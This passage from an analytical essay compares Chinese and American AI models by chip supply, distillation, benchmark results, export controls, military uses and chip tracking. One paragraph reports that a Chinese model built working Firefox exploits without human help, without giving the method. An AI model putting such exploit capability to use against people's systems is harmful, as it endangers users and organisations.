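A sevenfold disadvantage would put China about 22 months behind. If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips and Americans only Nvidia's, the 25-fold difference in output would put China about 37 months behind.

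Foreign chips explain part of the difference. Nvidia chips and capacity rented abroad make up about half the total in the table, so Chinese developers depend much less on Huawei than its importance in China suggests. With the five-to-one ratio, the expected gap falls to about 19 months, and it falls further if American companies spend a larger share of their compute on serving users. A Chinese lab that can put half as much compute into one model as its American rival would be eight months behind.

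Model quality also depends on more than compute. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon makes its own accelerators and has far more of them than Moonshot could obtain.

**Efficient methods** explain less than news coverage often suggests. The calculation already includes ordinary progress in algorithms, and American labs can copy the methods in DeepSeek's papers. Efficiency narrows the gap only if Chinese labs are better at it or keep their methods secret. Chinese labs have a stronger incentive to improve efficiency because they have fewer chips.

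The latest gains also came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results. This kind of training suits weaker hardware because generating the attempts is decode work, where Huawei's disadvantage is smaller. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot built the model on the same base as Kimi K3 and gave it much more reinforcement learning.

**Distillation**, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quoted one American official who considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

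The gap of a few months fits distillation, because a developer can copy a model only after it becomes available. But distillation probably can't explain everything, because a model that only imitated its American rivals would be unlikely to beat several of them. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 in October. Three leading American models scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

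Public benchmarks make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. If the same difference of about four months applies to Raschka's result, the true gap is about seven months, close to Barry's figure for cybersecurity.

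However, Chinese models do have real abilities. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. Cybersecurity scores can also understate what a developer can build. Maier notes that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write such attacks before releasing it.

**Unreleased models** probably add to the American lead. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese developers also delay releases. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service 12 days before releasing its parameters, so it was really 52 days behind. Nobody outside the companies knows how far apart the American and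 Chinese private models are.

Foreign chips and distillation are probably the main reasons Chinese models remain close to American ones, while public benchmarks and unreleased American models make the gap look smaller than it is. For the best public models, a gap of seven to ten months is more realistic than a gap of three.

Compute affects how many copies of a model a country can run, as well as how good its best model is. With seven times the compute, a country can run about seven times as many copies of the same model. Parrack argues that this matters more as AI improves, because the extra copies can do research, run experiments and work across the economy. Two countries with only slightly different models could therefore differ greatly in what they can do with them.

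### Do export controls help or hurt?

Supporters of export controls say the controls keep China's supply of compute far below America's, and their best evidence is the volume of chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, argue that Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030 because controls limit the improvements it most needs. More orders will not get Huawei the lithography machines and HBM it lacks.

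CSIS accepts that, in the near future, China can get enough chips for a leading model from imports, smuggling and its own production. But it argues that these sources won't be enough if a single model takes millions of chips by 2030. On that view, small gaps between models in 2026 don't show that the controls have failed, because their main effect is still to come.

Critics say that the controls gave Huawei the customers it needed to improve its chips and software. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, though his company has an obvious interest in selling to China. The shift in Chinese sales from Nvidia to Huawei supports part of the critics' argument. In August, James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the H200 had arrived too late for Nvidia because domestic chips were already taking over the market.

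Software is the critics' strongest evidence. DeepSeek gave up on training R2 on Ascend chips in 2025, but by late 2026 it was publishing kernels and serving code for them. A company that could buy as many Nvidia chips as it wanted would have had little reason to do that work. The code will still be useful after the memory shortage ends.

Supporters of the controls reply that extra demand does little for Huawei's output while memory is in short supply, and that Beijing wanted independence anyway. China set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips, and in 2026 it held back H200s that the United States was willing to sell. Critics can answer that the controls made this policy more urgent and led private companies to go along with it.

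Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different controls. Restrictions on finished chips send Chinese buyers to Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can sell them. The United States could allow more chip sales and still restrict machines and memory. It tried a version of this with the H200, but Beijing let in too few to show much about how buyers would choose if both governments allowed the sales.

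Several developments would help to settle the dispute:

- **Free choice between chips.** If Beijing let companies import H200s freely and they kept ordering Ascends, Huawei would no longer need the controls to keep its customers. A collapse in orders would suggest that the restrictions had been sustaining demand.
- **Memory production.** If the Chinese memory maker CXMT produced much more HBM in 2027 than analysts expect, the controls on memory-making equipment would look weaker than supporters believe.
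- **Training by independent companies.** A frontier model trained on Ascends without Huawei's engineers would support the critics' claim about software. Another failure like R2 would count against it.
- **The gap after rentals end.** If Chinese models fall further behind after the February 2027 deadline for rental licences, rented chips were probably doing much of the work.

The rental test will be hard to interpret because, as Parekh (2026) notes in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the US government and American labs moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time in November. If the gap grows to nine months, as Ahmed (2026) suggests it could in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, it will be difficult to tell which restriction caused the increase.

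CSIS also warns that, without an agreed measure of success, analysts praise the controls after one event and condemn them after the next. The gap between models is a poor measure by itself because it also depends on distillation and release dates. Total compute, the size of the largest working cluster and the share of training done on domestic chips would be better measures of the hardware.

### Military uses

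Many documented military uses of AI need little compute. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots. Even the fastest Jetson Orin does less than a tenth as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. Software that recognises a vehicle in a camera image has to run on the drone, where weight and battery power limit the choice of chip.

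Some language tools are also small. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama for military intelligence. At 8 bits per parameter, a model that size fits on one gaming card. The Firefox attacks show that a larger downloaded model can also do potentially harmful work with modest computing.

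More compute mainly lets armed forces do more at once. They can search more satellite images and intercepted messages, run more simulations, or operate more hacking agents. Parrack includes military work among the uses of America's larger compute supply. But armed forces usually need only a small share of their country's chips, so a national shortage is likely to affect companies before it affects high-priority military projects.

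Little reliable information is available about the PLA's own hardware. CSET found 97 AI chips in the 2020 PLA purchase records it studied, nearly all designed by American companies. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a growing number of PLA contractors claimed to use only domestic hardware, such as Huawei's chips, but it also found recent patents from military-linked researchers that mentioned Nvidia's A100. The PLA seems to be moving towards domestic chips, but tenders and patents don't show how many it has installed or how well they work.

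### Rules that depend on tracking chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators. If nearly all of them come from a few American companies, the US government can use sales records to see who might be training a frontier model. Its new limit on renting chips to Chinese customers relies on such records.

Sales records can also help check what developers report. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. A company known to have bought 50,000 accelerators would struggle to deny that it could reach those thresholds.

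Older hardware is only a small weakness in this approach. Nvidia's V100 falls below the US export thresholds, but doing 10²⁶ operations in six months at 25% utilisation would take about 206,000 of them. The cards alone would draw 62 megawatts, and connecting so many would be extremely difficult. CPUs would be even less practical.

Ascends are a much bigger weakness. At 30% utilisation, about 27,500 Ascend 910Cs could do the same work in six months. That is 6% of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. American companies would have no record of who bought them, and Chinese law doesn't require Huawei to tell the United States.

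Tracking sales is even less useful for controlling how people use a finished model. Two Ascend servers can hold Kimi K3, and far less hardware can run the smaller models needed for many military and criminal uses. A rule triggered by orders of thousands of chips will miss all of these users.

Regulators could look for large data centres instead. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity from satellite images and public documents, without sales records. The method works best for large new sites with visible cooling and power equipment. CSIS warns that China could hide clusters at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where heavy electricity use would not stand out. Images also can't show whether a data centre is used to train models or to answer users' questions.

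Counting chips at the factory would be more reliable, because production remains concentrated even as the number of designers grows. But an international count would require China to report SMIC's and CXMT's output and let others check it. Chinese companies now have good reason to keep those figures secret, since disclosing them would show the United States where its controls were working.
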